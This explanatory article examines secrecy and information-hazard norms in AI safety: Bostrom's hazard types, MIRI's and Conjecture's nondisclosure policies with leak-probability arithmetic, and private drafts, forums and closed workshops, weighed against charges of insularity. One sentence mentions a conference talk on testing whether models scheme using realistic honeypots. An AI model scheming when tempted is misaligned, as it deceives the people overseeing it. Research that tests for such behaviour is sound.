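# Secrecy and information-hazard norms in AI safety, and the charge of insularity

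## Information hazards and the charge of insularity

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Researchers distinguish this from capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful whatever their goals, but the two are hard to separate in practice. An insight into how an AI system reasons might help one team control it and help another build a more powerful one. Some alignment organizations have therefore kept their results private, discouraged people from circulating ideas they think dangerous, and limited some discussions to selected people. Critics, many of them inside the field, argue that people who work this way cut themselves off from correction, and a few go further and speak of cults.

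### Bostrom's definition and three of his types

The term at the centre of the dispute, "information hazard" (or "infohazard"), comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom left out false information because the ways it hurts people are mostly obvious.

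An information hazard is a risk of harm, so information can be hazardous even if it never causes any. A paper on a plausibly dangerous technology counts even if the technology later turns out to be safe, according to an explainer written for the research group Convergence Analysis. The explainer advises against applying the label to a whole field such as biology, and suggests "potential information hazard" for cases where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm. Much of the worry about alignment research is close to the boundary between the two terms, because the feared harm often depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

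Bostrom's catalogue has more than thirty entries. Three of them matter most for AI.

A *data hazard* lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes a case from 2013, when researchers reported a new subtype of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralize. The researchers asked to publish without depositing the gene sequence in a public database, and the journal agreed because no antitoxin yet existed. The decision also limited how many groups could work on an antitoxin, and it protected the original report from challenge until other laboratories received strains of the organism. Their results contradicted the report on both how different the sequence was and whether existing antitoxins worked.

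An *idea hazard* is a general idea that can cause harm even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb. A well-prepared developer can work out the details from there, and demonstrating that a bomb is possible makes imitation more likely. Alignment researchers who hold back results mostly fear this type of hazard, which is also harder to contain. The botulinum researchers could cut a sequence out of their paper and publish the rest, but almost any useful description of a dangerous idea conveys the idea. Withholding the idea usually means withholding what an outsider would need to check it.

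An *attention hazard* can arise even from public knowledge. Someone looking for an effective way to do harm has countless options to search through, and a warning can shorten the search. Lewis and colleagues cite American concern about bioterrorism, which prompted al-Qaeda to start a bioweapons programme. More recently, scientists assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published their methods. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, objected that media coverage then explained the implications to everyone else.

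Suppressing information can also draw attention to it. *Can Knowledge Hurt You?*, an educational video script by Liu and Writer, describes how the American government published a general account of the atomic bomb in 1945 and then deleted a few sentences from the next edition. The deleted sentences were about fission products that slow a reactor down. Soviet researchers noticed the deletion and learned from it that the effect was important.

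Lewis and colleagues observe that how hazardous a fact is depends on who might misuse it. If the likely misusers are few and highly skilled, people can share an easy discovery widely, since the misusers probably have it or soon will. If they are many and unskilled, publishing even an easy discovery may help them do something they could not have done alone. Applied to AI, this reasoning counts against some secrecy, because the actors best placed to build a dangerous system are large laboratories with strong researchers. It counts much less against withholding an idea that those laboratories would be slow to find.

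### Two senses of "infohazard"

In conversation, the meaning of "infohazard", short for "information hazard", has shifted. Some people use it for information that harms whoever learns it, and others for information that endangers everyone if it spreads.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer whose work did most to start the alignment field, argued in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* that "infohazard" should be kept for things a person would rather not hear. His standard example is a spoiler for a half-read novel. Reading the DNA sequence of smallpox, by contrast, does the reader no harm. Someone who holds such a secret may even profit by using or selling it, but society as a whole would prefer that nobody knew it. He settled on the word "exfohazard" for this kind of information after trying several suggestions from readers.

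The new word has had modest success. One commenter replied that biodefence specialists already use "infohazard" in Bostrom's broad sense and should keep doing so, and Convergence Analysis likewise treats harm to the knower as only one subset of infohazards. The philosopher Anders Sandberg, whose scheme Liu and Writer follow, divides them differently, into information that hurts the knower directly, information that spoils a state of mind (as spoilers and temptations do), and "external" hazards that let someone do damage in the world. In a real case of an external hazard, someone anonymously posted a simpler recipe for the opioid fentanyl in the 1990s, and illegal laboratories used it to make far more of the drug.

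The dispute over the word "infohazard" bears on the charge that AI safety resembles a cult. Yudkowsky worried that the word had picked up "strange and mystical connotations" from its use for knowledge that harms the knower. An outsider who hears that a group guards such knowledge may well think of a sect. But the disputes over AI secrecy are almost entirely about information that endangers everyone. Researchers who decline to publish a technique because it might speed up the building of a dangerous machine are making a more ordinary claim, of the sort virologists and weapons scientists also make, though it may be mistaken.

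### Trade secrets, privacy and embarrassment

Bostrom's catalogue of information hazards covers most of the reasons organizations keep secrets. It includes an "intellectual property hazard", the risk that a rival firm obtains a company's methods, and an "embarrassment hazard", the risk of distress or lost reputation when awkward facts come out. Liu and Writer put corporate trade secrets in the same class as military plans. In AI safety, though, "information hazard" usually implies danger to the public, which gives the term its moral weight.

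A workable way to distinguish information hazards from other secrets is to ask whom disclosure would hurt. An information hazard, in the sense that matters here, is the only kind whose disclosure harms the public. Disclosing a trade secret weakens its owner's position against competitors, and a breach of personal privacy hurts the person the information describes. Disclosing an embarrassing fact damages the organization's reputation but may benefit the public.

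One document can pass several of these tests at once. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, a former OpenAI employee described the company's publication review. Policy, communications and legal staff reportedly searched papers and blog posts for potentially unflattering implications, and most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. Suppose a researcher under such a system submits a paper showing how to get around the safeguards on the company's newest model. Criminals could use the method, so the paper is an information hazard. Competitors could also learn how the safeguards work, and customers and regulators would learn that the product is less safe than they had thought. A manager who blocks the paper can sincerely cite the danger to the public even if the decision is really due to concerns about competition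 and reputation. Nobody outside the company could tell which concern was decisive, and the manager might not be sure either.

Others besides commercial firms face this suspicion. A commentary on the botulinum episode, which Lewis and colleagues quote, called it unethical to impede research competitors for "personal, professional, or commercial motives".

### The organizations and the three practices

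The same few bodies come up again and again in this dispute.

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded in 2000 under another name, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*; it long worked on the mathematical theory of alignment, and by early 2026 its research page, in a copy on the Longterm Wiki, gave its focus as trying to halt the development of ever more general AI through talks with policymakers.
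- The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) develops and teaches workshops on how to think more rationally.
- LessWrong is the online forum of the "rationalist" community, which formed around Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, and many alignment researchers publish there first.
- Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where effort does the most good, and its donors dominate the funding of AI safety.
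- Conjecture is a London AI safety company that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour started in March 2022, as Rocketlist's *Conjecture* records.
- METR is a non-profit that tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities.

Three practices are in dispute, and they need not go together. The first is private research, and MIRI is the best-known case. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of its work would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning results stay internal unless someone explicitly decides to release them.

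Caution about sharing ideas is up to individual researchers and needs no policy. A researcher with a worrying idea withholds it or consults colleagues before posting it, partly because of the unilateralist's curse, the tendency of a harmful act to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning people can do it alone.

The third practice is keeping closed spaces, meaning forums, documents, mailing lists and meetings open only to selected people. Some venues are only partly closed. Anyone can read the AI Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, but membership requires "significant trust" from existing members, and the moderators do not consider a job in alignment enough to qualify.

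### The charge in its mild and strong forms

The insularity charge is the claim that a community is closed to outside people, evidence and criticism. In its mild form, it is a complaint about error, and people in AI safety make it about their own field. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, who were asked what mistakes the field had made. "Being too insular" was among the most common themes, along with relying too much on theoretical argument and thinking too little independently. The sample was small and informal, and there was no consensus among the respondents. Nobody from MIRI took part, although many respondents criticized it. All 17 were at least somewhat persuaded that AI could threaten human existence, so the complaint came from people who take the subject seriously.

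Transformer makes the fullest case that the field is insular. Young researchers can train, get funding and publish without leaving a community concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues and funders are often also friends, housemates or partners. People there can mistake groupthink for truth, and a few ideas can come to dominate. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, collected non-academic safety researchers' reasons for avoiding the usual machine learning venues. One was that they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to. Funding also ties the community together. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into AI work since January 2024, and MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists it among the institute's largest contributors. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its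 own main funder.

Transformer attributes the closure to haste, the cost of computing, slow peer review and the ease of working with people one already knows, and hardly at all to fear of dangerous ideas. If that is right, most of the insularity would remain even if MIRI published all its files. Critics who blame infohazard norms have to show that the norms add to the insularity beyond these other causes.

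The strong form of the charge is that the community is a cult or breeds cults. In *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults*, the journalist Max Read called rationalism a breeding ground for "cult-like objects" while writing about the Zizians, a small group that reporters have linked to six violent deaths. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist who interviewed ten people connected with such groups, reaches a more mixed conclusion in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025). Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless, and finds the wider community "remarkably functional".

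Brennan's account describes secrecy at Leverage Research, an organization on the community's edge. Its research teams were siloed, keeping their work from one another as well as from the public. The healthier teams therefore could not act as a check on the ones that were going wrong, some of which grew paranoid about sabotage. This is evidence that secrecy can make a troubled group worse. But Leverage's troubled teams were studying psychology and drifting into the occult, and nobody there was keeping dangerous AI research secret, so the case bears only indirectly on the norms of alignment organizations.

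### Where the sides part

Few people on any side deny that some true information is dangerous, or that secrecy can do damage. Some defend withholding as the caution that dangerous knowledge demands, some think it makes a group cult-like, and others would accept it only under rules that outsiders can check. Their disagreements come down to a handful of questions:

- Should a person who thinks an idea safe to publish hold back because colleagues think otherwise?
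- Have scientists who censored themselves voluntarily, with no law compelling them, ever managed to keep a dangerous discovery from spreading?
- What did the rules do to the people who lived under them, and could those people speak about it afterwards?
- How many errors survived because no outsider could see them? Liu and Writer mention Chernobyl, where the Soviet government knew of flaws in the reactor and the operators did not.
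- Whom does the secrecy serve? Bostrom himself warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on cultures of secrecy in which "access to deeper secrets conveys higher status".

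## How the secrecy policies at MIRI and Conjecture worked

MIRI and Conjecture both published unusually full accounts of how they kept research private, so outsiders can judge the rules even where they cannot judge the research. MIRI announced that it would not publish research by default and left most of the details to its staff. Conjecture wrote detailed rules that included access lists, a chain of command and advice about what to tell romantic partners.

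### MIRI's rule of November 2018

Before 2018, when MIRI worried that a result might be dangerous, it checked the result and then published it. It did this with logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member and the president of CFAR, recalled that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure the theory was harmless before releasing it, even though it involved no practical engineering.

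Under MIRI's nondisclosed-by-default policy, researchers needed a reason to release a result, whereas before they had needed a reason to withhold one. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that a decision to release a result would usually depend on "a specific anticipated safety upside". Even a harmless result would stay private if it had no obvious benefit for safety.

The rule applied mainly to a set of projects that MIRI had announced the year before. Soares said in general terms that the researchers were looking for new foundations for optimization, the process by which a system searches for good solutions. They wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that developers use to train nearly all modern AI, because they thought it produced systems too opaque to align. Soares also mentioned that they wrote much of their code in the programming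 language Haskell, but he said MIRI would not distribute the technical details "anytime soon".

MIRI's older programme, Agent Foundations, continued alongside the new work. It deals with theoretical questions such as how a system can reason about a larger world that contains it. Soares did not list which work would remain public, but he wrote that the policy covered "most" research, and he directed newcomers to MIRI's published introductions to Agent Foundations.

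MIRI kept research private partly for fear of helping capabilities research, and partly for speed and concentration. Soares mentioned, for instance, that he had solved the original version of a problem from the Agent Foundations agenda, and that the paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually", because he was not spending much time writing papers. Outsiders therefore could not infer from MIRI's silence that it had found anything hazardous.

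MIRI had already tried a stricter arrangement on a small scale, in "closed" research retreats and rooms. Soares defined these as places where everyone present knew, and knew that the others knew, that nobody would share the ideas outside, except "perhaps after some lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everyone's active support. The organization-wide policy did not require unanimity. It also moved the safety check later, so staff could share an insight with colleagues first and consider its dangers only before sending it further.

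Soares did not say who would decide whether to release a result, and he set no date for reviewing what MIRI had withheld. He warned that delays could be very long, since it can take years to see where an insight leads. MIRI could also choose to release a finding to the general public, to other closed safety groups, or only to groups with a strong commitment to security and the common good.

Individual researchers could negotiate exceptions. Evan Hubinger joined MIRI after an internship at OpenAI, where he had worked with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He worked on inner alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to adopt the goal its developers are training it towards. Most of his colleagues' research was private by default, but Hubinger announced that his would remain public by default and that MIRI had agreed his agenda was a reasonable exception. He said he would still review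 results for possible harm, but would try to publish anything he did not believe posed a meaningful risk, and would keep working with people at OpenAI, DeepMind and other institutions.

Someone replying to Hubinger's announcement also read the general rule loosely, saying that if all the researchers on a programme thought it should obviously be public, it should be, without any bureaucracy. But the same person warned that the incentives in machine learning favour publication so strongly that many people would call a result obviously safe when the evidence did not support it.

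The press took the change as a break with the habits of computer science, where researchers routinely post papers online. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called it the most extreme reaction its reporters had seen to worries about openness. "Radio silent" was an exaggeration, because MIRI had just published a long account of its aims, its reasons and the drawbacks it expected. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about its consequences. However, MIRI had not promised to report the results, so the data would depend on what MIRI and its staff later chose to disclose.

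### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* on 29 July 2022, about four months after the company started. According to its launch notice, its founders and early staff were mostly alumni of EleutherAI, an open-source community that built freely available language models. People there had found information hazards difficult to handle in public. Conjecture published the policy partly so that others could hold it to account ("shame on us if we break this principle") and partly because it hoped other organizations would adopt compatible rules.

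Conjecture's policy covered only information that could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. It expressly excluded "PR hazards" and "reputational hazards", so a manager could not properly use it to hide an embarrassing result. Three of its five examples were code, techniques and theories that make it possible to train AI systems faster. The other two were the fact that Conjecture had used a published technique for faster training and the fact that it was interested in using one. Staff were not to reveal either, because the news would draw attention to the technique. In Bostrom's terms, these are attention hazards.

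Conjecture assigned each project one of three levels:

| Level | Who may know | How staff may share it | Who must agree before it moves down a level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Specific individuals, inside or outside the company | Only with people on the project's list | Every project member and the coordinator |
| Private | One or more groups, such as Conjecture plus another alignment organization | With members of those groups, but not in papers or on public forums | Every project member, plus a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
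| Public | Anyone | Freely, but with discretion | No one: there is no lower level |

Every secret or private project needed an *access document* listing who knew about the project and any "whitelisted" facts that members had agreed they could share more widely. Conjecture classified whole projects where it could, because people can keep track of a few secrets more easily than a hundred. The company accepted that this would make more information secret than necessary.

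An *infohazard coordinator* had access to every secret and private project. The first was Connor Leahy, the chief executive. The policy gave a line of succession by first name, with "Gabe" and "Sid" (the co-founders Gabriel Alfour and Sid Black) followed by "Adam" (presumably Adam Shimi, an early member of staff). Conjecture wanted whoever was running the company to know about all of its work, so it left the judgement about what was dangerous to the person most responsible for its commercial success.

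For everyone else, the rule was "need to know". Staff could tell colleagues only that they were working on something secret. Ideally, nobody without a need to know would learn how many secret projects existed or who worked on them. The policy deliberately siloed secret work, which MIRI's announcement did not call for.

Making a project secret was much easier than releasing it. Anyone could ask for a new project to start as secret, and Leahy had to justify any refusal. Conjecture also wanted any new technical or conceptual project that could "conceivably" lead to capabilities progress to start as secret by default. To add someone to a secret project, a member had to consult the project leader and give all the other members a chance to object. If someone objected, the coordinator decided, and the coordinator could veto the newcomer even when the members were unanimous.

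Publication required the most agreement. The trusted outsiders under consideration included Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hubinger and John Wentworth, all of whom work on alignment, but none had yet confirmed. Such a panel could catch a mistake by Conjecture's staff but would be less likely to catch one that the whole field shared.

One reader complained that this was a process, not a policy, and that apart from the five examples it gave little help with deciding whether a particular idea was hazardous. The criticism is fair, because the procedure specified whom staff should ask but left the answer to the judgement of Leahy and the project leaders. Conjecture planned to write better guidelines after trying the procedure for some months.

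### Honesty, leaks and dismissal

Conjecture promised what it called "meta-honesty": an employee asked directly would admit to following a policy of hiding some information and explain why. In one of the company's examples, an employee at a conference could describe the public projects and mention that secret ones existed. In another, if someone at a social gathering brought up an idea related to a secret project, the employee could listen but not share ideas in return, even if the two might never meet again. Conjecture described the resulting delay as "a feature and not a bug".

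The promise applied only to direct questions. In accompanying non-binding advice, Conjecture told staff that it was usually easier and safer to talk about other work and avoid implying that information hazards existed at all. A visitor who did not know what to ask could leave with a misleading picture of the company even if nobody lied.

Conjecture asked employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeated the policy. The company would immediately dismiss anyone who leaked a secret intentionally, including senior leaders. It promised to be lenient about honest mistakes, especially in the first few months, because it wanted people to report them quickly. The coordinator decided whether a leak was intentional, and everyone who already knew the secret could see how the decision was made. If the suspect was Leahy, Alfour would take over the case, and the company might bring in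 outside reviewers.

By default, staff shared secret and private information by word of mouth and kept it out of writing where possible. This reduces accidental leaks but leaves later reviewers less to examine.

The company expected the rules to strain its staff, many of whom were young immigrants who socialized mainly with colleagues. It thought it should generally avoid employing people who had difficulty keeping secrets. It also considered ensuring that no one worked only on secret projects, and giving a trusted friend a general outline of a colleague's secret work, but it guaranteed neither.

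### The leak arithmetic

Conjecture used a short calculation to justify restricting information within the company. If each of 30 people independently keeps every secret with probability *p*, the probability that all 30 do so is *p*³⁰. This is 74% if *p* is 99%, 21% if *p* is 95%, and 4% if *p* is 90%. Conjecture concluded that secrets known to everyone in the company "will leak out". That is too strong if *p* is 99%, because the secrets would then probably be kept, and Conjecture did not say which value of *p* it thought realistic.

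The result also depends heavily on the assumption that people leak independently. Colleagues sign the same agreements and pick up the same habits, so people at the same company are likely to be similarly careful. If leaks cluster like this, the chance of no leak is higher than *p*³⁰. At one extreme, where either everyone keeps quiet or everyone talks, the chance is *p*. At the other, where no two people ever leak together, it is 70% for a *p* of 99% and can be zero for a *p* of 95% or 90%. So if each person is 90% reliable, the chance that nobody leaks could be anywhere from zero to 90%, a range that includes Conjecture's 4%.

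The calculation also uses the same reliability for everyone. If 29 people never leaked and one had a 70% chance of keeping quiet, the average would still be 99%, but the secrets would stay safe only 70% of the time. The sensible remedy would then be to withhold them from that person rather than silo all 30.

The calculation also leaves out time. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping quiet for a year, and the years are independent, the chance that all 30 keep quiet for five years is about 22%.

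Siloing makes each secret safer. If *p*, each person's chance of keeping a secret, is 95%, a secret that only five people know has a 77% chance of not leaking. If the company divides 30 people into six such groups, the chance that none of them leaks is still 21%, but a leaker can give away only one project instead of all six.

Even that benefit depends on people staying as reliable when they are siloed. Conjecture warned that someone who felt stressed or isolated was more likely to breach secrecy. If isolation reduced each person's reliability from 99% to 94%, a secret shared by five isolated people would be no safer than one shared by 30 people who weren't isolated.

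### Who decided, who could appeal and what outsiders learned

Staff at Conjecture could find out who had to agree to a decision and who would settle a dispute, but MIRI's announcement didn't specify either. MIRI's looser arrangement had some advantages for a researcher who wanted to publish. Hubinger could negotiate a different default for a whole research agenda, whereas at Conjecture a single colleague could block a release indefinitely.

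A reader of Conjecture's policy noticed that the unanimity rule made it harder to relax the secrecy around a piece of information as more people learned it. If each of ten members has a 90% chance of agreeing to a release, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is only 35%. Neither the coordinator nor the outside advisers could overrule a member who refused, though the advisers could stop a publication.

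Neither organization described a way for staff to appeal a secrecy decision to anyone outside. The closest thing at Conjecture was a quarterly meeting where the whole company would discuss the policy and employees could suggest changes. An employee whom Leahy found guilty of an intentional leak had no stated right of appeal, though colleagues who knew the secret could see how Leahy reached the verdict.

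MIRI told outsiders roughly what it was trying to do and why it was withholding the details. Conjecture explained how it handled secrets, leaving out only its information-security measures, but it did not want outsiders to know how many secret projects it had. Outsiders could not check whether a particular result at either organization was dangerous enough to withhold, or whether staff had followed the rules.

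### Whether the policies are still in force

Conjecture's policy has probably lapsed in practice. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was coming to an end, and left for ControlAI, a non-profit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. His profile on ControlAI's website lists him as US Executive Director. Conjecture's nondisclosure agreements may still bind former staff, but outsiders cannot tell because the company did not publish the terms with the policy.

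MIRI does not appear to have announced an end to its secrecy rule, so the rule may still formally apply. But it now covers much less work. In December 2020 Soares reported that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed, and in 2023 the institute made policy and communications its priorities. MIRI's 2018 announcement did not provide for releasing results after a project ended, so any findings stay private unless someone at MIRI decides to publish them.

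## Private documents, members-only forums and closed meetings

Much discussion in AI safety happens out of public view even where no secrecy policy applies. Researchers share drafts with people they know, write on a forum where only members can post freely, and meet at invitation-only workshops. They give various reasons, but fear of spreading dangerous ideas is seldom the main one.

### Drafts in Google Docs

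The usual private document is a Google Docs draft that only people invited by the author can open and comment on, line by line. A LessWrong user who had received such invitations asked, in *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs*, why these drafts attracted so much more discussion than public posts. They often had about ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post, some from people who almost never wrote in public. Many arguments in the comments were never published, because the draft's author disagreed with them or had no room for them.

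A member of LessWrong's team, who posts as Raemon, replied that some people had hazardous or semi-secret material to discuss, or an employer's reputation to protect. But Raemon thought that for many documents, secrecy mattered less than feeling safe. In public, a careless remark can attract critics who miss the point, and the writer then has to argue about a side issue or appear to be ignoring them. Another user, Lukas Gloor, said that polishing a comment for a public forum took three to five times as long, which often removed the motivation to comment. Gloor also worried that strangers would mistake a speculative remark about what an AI might do for a confident prediction.

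The fullest defence came from a user called Thrasymachus, who argued that authors who choose their readers can approach the best critics directly. Those critics have a reason to make an effort because the author has implicitly promised to take them seriously. The author can also make embarrassing mistakes without leaving a permanent public record. Thrasymachus saw this as a sensible division of labour in which a small group refines early work and the public gets a version the author is willing to stand behind. If the small group was an echo chamber, public debate can still catch what it missed.

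Sharing drafts privately only works if the finished version is published and newcomers can get into the small groups. One participant had seen a couple of important drafts only after learning of them by accident and asking for access, and both were still unpublished. The same person found private documents more stressful than public forums, because a dumb comment might mean no more invitations. Private documents therefore spare the author the fear of looking foolish, but less established commenters may feel it more.

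Thrasymachus suggested that members of private circles could look out for promising outsiders on public forums and invite them in. Another participant answered that people generally don't do this, and that they don't repost their private comments in public either.

A private document's author mostly decides how much of it becomes public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shared a draft of a statement about the company's plans for AGI, and one of its readers later published the resulting criticism as *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*. The post set passages from the draft beside the comments and Altman's final text, but left out some of the draft at Altman's request.

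### A funder's retreat from public debate

Open Philanthropy had more experience of openness than most funders. One of its leaders had written in 2007 that big foundations showed mind-blowing arrogance by keeping their reasoning confidential. About a decade later, the same person explained in *Some thoughts on public discourse* why public debate now seemed less useful and seemed to have greater drawbacks.

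After years of publishing its reasoning in detail, the organization could name hardly any cases where a public comment from an unexpected source had changed its views by raising an important new point. Most of the valuable criticism came from a small number of well-informed people who tended to have a relationship with the organization already. Public writing also gave hostile readers something to quote in bad faith, and a damaged reputation made it harder to hire and to consult experts.

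This is better evidence than a guess by someone who had never tried openness, but it can't show whether outsiders had little to offer or Open Philanthropy failed to recognize what they offered. The author conceded that the fault might be Open Philanthropy's, and that part of the change came from having become an insider who could usually get information privately.

The account is mostly about what Open Philanthropy gained and lost, but several readers replied that other people had gained a great deal. One said the organization's published research had saved months of duplicated work, and another warned that sharing through personal networks leaves out competent people who don't know whom to ask. The author had a similar worry about how the next generation of informed critics would develop "if all substantive conversations are happening offline".

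The 2012 essay *Why I prefer public conversations* describes public conversation as a public good that also benefits people who take no part in it. It quotes Yudkowsky, whose institute later made private research its default, as saying he usually declined to correspond with one person because writing to thousands took no more time.

### The Alignment Forum

The AI Alignment Forum publishes its discussions but restricts who can join them directly. According to its 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, about 50 to 100 members could post and comment without review, and could promote other people's writing from LessWrong to the forum. Most of these members worked at organizations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, or collaborated with people who did.

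Non-members could get a post onto the forum in two ways. They could publish it on LessWrong and hope that a member or administrator would promote it, or submit it to the forum and get a decision within three days, with at least a sentence of explanation if it was rejected. In the meantime, the submission appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could discuss it. Several hundred researchers had contributed to the forum by then, so most contributors were evidently not members.

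The submission queue was new. Earlier that year, in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a researcher complained that they had applied three times and had reached the moderators only through a personal contact. The researcher had co-written a post on the forum but couldn't reply to the comments on it because they weren't a member.

An administrator apologized and called the inability to reply a bug. The administrator explained that the team did not normally answer applications, but kept them on file to consult when it next decided whom to invite. The researcher accepted that the standard for admission could be high but wanted to know what it was. Because membership depended so heavily on trust, the forum risked looking like an "old boys' club".

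The administrator defended restricted membership as a way to maintain quality. When the team was setting up the forum, researchers told it almost unanimously that they would not take part in an open one, because nearly all open forums were poor. Members also act as curators, which requires more trust than posting does. The administrator did not cite information hazards, which could hardly have been a reason, since anyone can read the forum.

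The two were partly arguing about the word "closed". The researcher meant that outsiders had no reliable way to join the discussion, while the administrator seemed to mean that a contribution had to meet a high standard before it appeared. The queue of August 2021 partly addressed the researcher's complaint by giving outsiders a decision and a reason, though still not a vote on what the forum should promote.

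### Workshops and non-attribution rules

FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, runs a series of Alignment Workshops for researchers, company staff and policy experts. All its events are invitation-only. People who want to attend fill in the *FAR.AI Events Expression of Interest Form* with their research interests and preferably a link to their publications. FAR.AI tells them not to expect a response.

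*My First AI Safety Workshop* (Lim, 2026) is a newcomer's account of the London workshop of March 2026. Lim already had a place on a fellowship that accepts fewer than 1% of applicants, and only about 15% of the fellows who applied to the workshop were invited. Lim found senior people surprisingly willing to talk, and thought the selectivity helped because everyone had passed a certain bar and could start from some trust, though people who were not admitted might see it differently.

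FAR.AI has strict rules on reporting what is said at its workshops. At the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), held on 6 July, every conversation at the venue and every message on the event's platforms was off the record by default. Participants could clearly agree to put a conversation on the record, and speakers in the main room could choose to go on the record. Journalists wearing badges could attend and move around freely. FAR.AI could remove anyone who broke the rules or restrict their attendance at future events. The same rules had applied at the *London Alignment Workshop* (2026).

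A fair amount of what is said at closed meetings is published anyway. Lim published an account of the London conversations without naming the people in them. Three weeks after the Seoul meeting, which drew nearly 200 people, FAR.AI posted a summary of the talks, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*. It had also posted a summary of a December 2025 meeting of more than 300 researchers, *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). The organizers of an early workshop in San Francisco, which 80 machine learning researchers attended in February 2023, went further and released recordings and transcripts that included the audience's questions and interruptions (*Alignment Workshop talks*).

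The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, is somewhat easier to get into. Golden Gate Institute's *The Curve* (2026) describes the October 2026 meeting as invitation-only, but anyone, including journalists, could apply through the same process. Individual tickets cost between $450 and $1,200 depending on the purchase date, with discounts for people who could not afford them. The organizers planned to post videos of some sessions and hold others under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not identify the speaker or anyone else present. They wanted speakers to be able to "go beyond their public positions". *Reflections on The Curve 2025* (2025) quotes from a public attendee list for the previous year's conference.

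The Chatham House Rule lets participants repeat an argument without identifying the speaker, so outsiders can criticize the argument but can't tell whether the speaker had relevant expertise or a financial interest in the conclusion. An off-the-record rule is stricter, because nobody may report a remark without permission. MIRI's closed retreats kept the ideas themselves private.

The *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026* (2026), held in Oxford in May, welcomed people from any background and streamed its proceedings online, but its programme marked one talk "not broadcast". Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind was scheduled to speak about testing whether models scheme by using realistic honeypots, which are situations that tempt an AI system to misbehave. Details of such tests could be sensitive, but speakers also keep talks offline because the work is unfinished.

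### How academics close their discussions

In the dispute over Alignment Forum membership, the administrator argued that most academic discussion is closed too, and asked which other field showed its members' comments to the public. Other fields do keep some discussion private. Journals usually keep reviewers' names and reports confidential. The Gordon Research Conferences, a long-established series in the natural sciences, treat presentations as private communication and forbid recording. Researchers in many fields also send drafts to friends before submitting them.

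The researcher replied that no academic discussion was closed in the sense that mattered, since anyone could in theory get a paper accepted, attend the conference and join in. In practice, the researcher had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference, and to discuss it there, than to get a post onto the forum. This is one person's experience, from before the forum opened its submission queue, but it reflects a real difference. Anyone can send a paper to a journal, and the editor has to respond to it. The editor also chooses the reviewers and can refuse to publish until the author has dealt with their objections, whereas authors who circulate a Google Doc choose their own critics and can ignore them.

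Peer review has faults too. Transformer describes it as slow, unpaid and often bad in computer science, where overworked reviewers increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told the publication that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". The Alignment Forum's three-day limit is much shorter, but its moderators were deciding whether a post suited the forum, which is a much smaller job than checking its results.

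### Closed and inward-looking

A group can publish everything it writes and still have hardly any readers outside the group. This is largely Transformer's complaint about AI safety. Researchers often share their work without paywalls, and it gets vigorous discussion, but "only in select circles". *Doing EA Better*, a critique of effective altruism, draws a similar distinction by listing intellectual insularity and opaque decision-making as separate faults.

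People gave David Krueger several reasons for avoiding machine learning venues, none of which involved keeping anything secret. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to.

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, shows that a field can be inward-looking without hiding anything. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing, the older field of how computers handle language, have complained that newcomers to interpretability do not meaningfully engage with mainstream venues and so tend to "reinvent" existing methods. The newcomers could have looked those methods up, so more openness on either side would not have helped much. The two groups lacked the habit of reading and reviewing each other's work.

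Outsiders caused some of the distance. Krueger recalled that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Researchers in a field viewed this way will talk mainly to one another, however much they publish. Academic attitudes have begun to change, and Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

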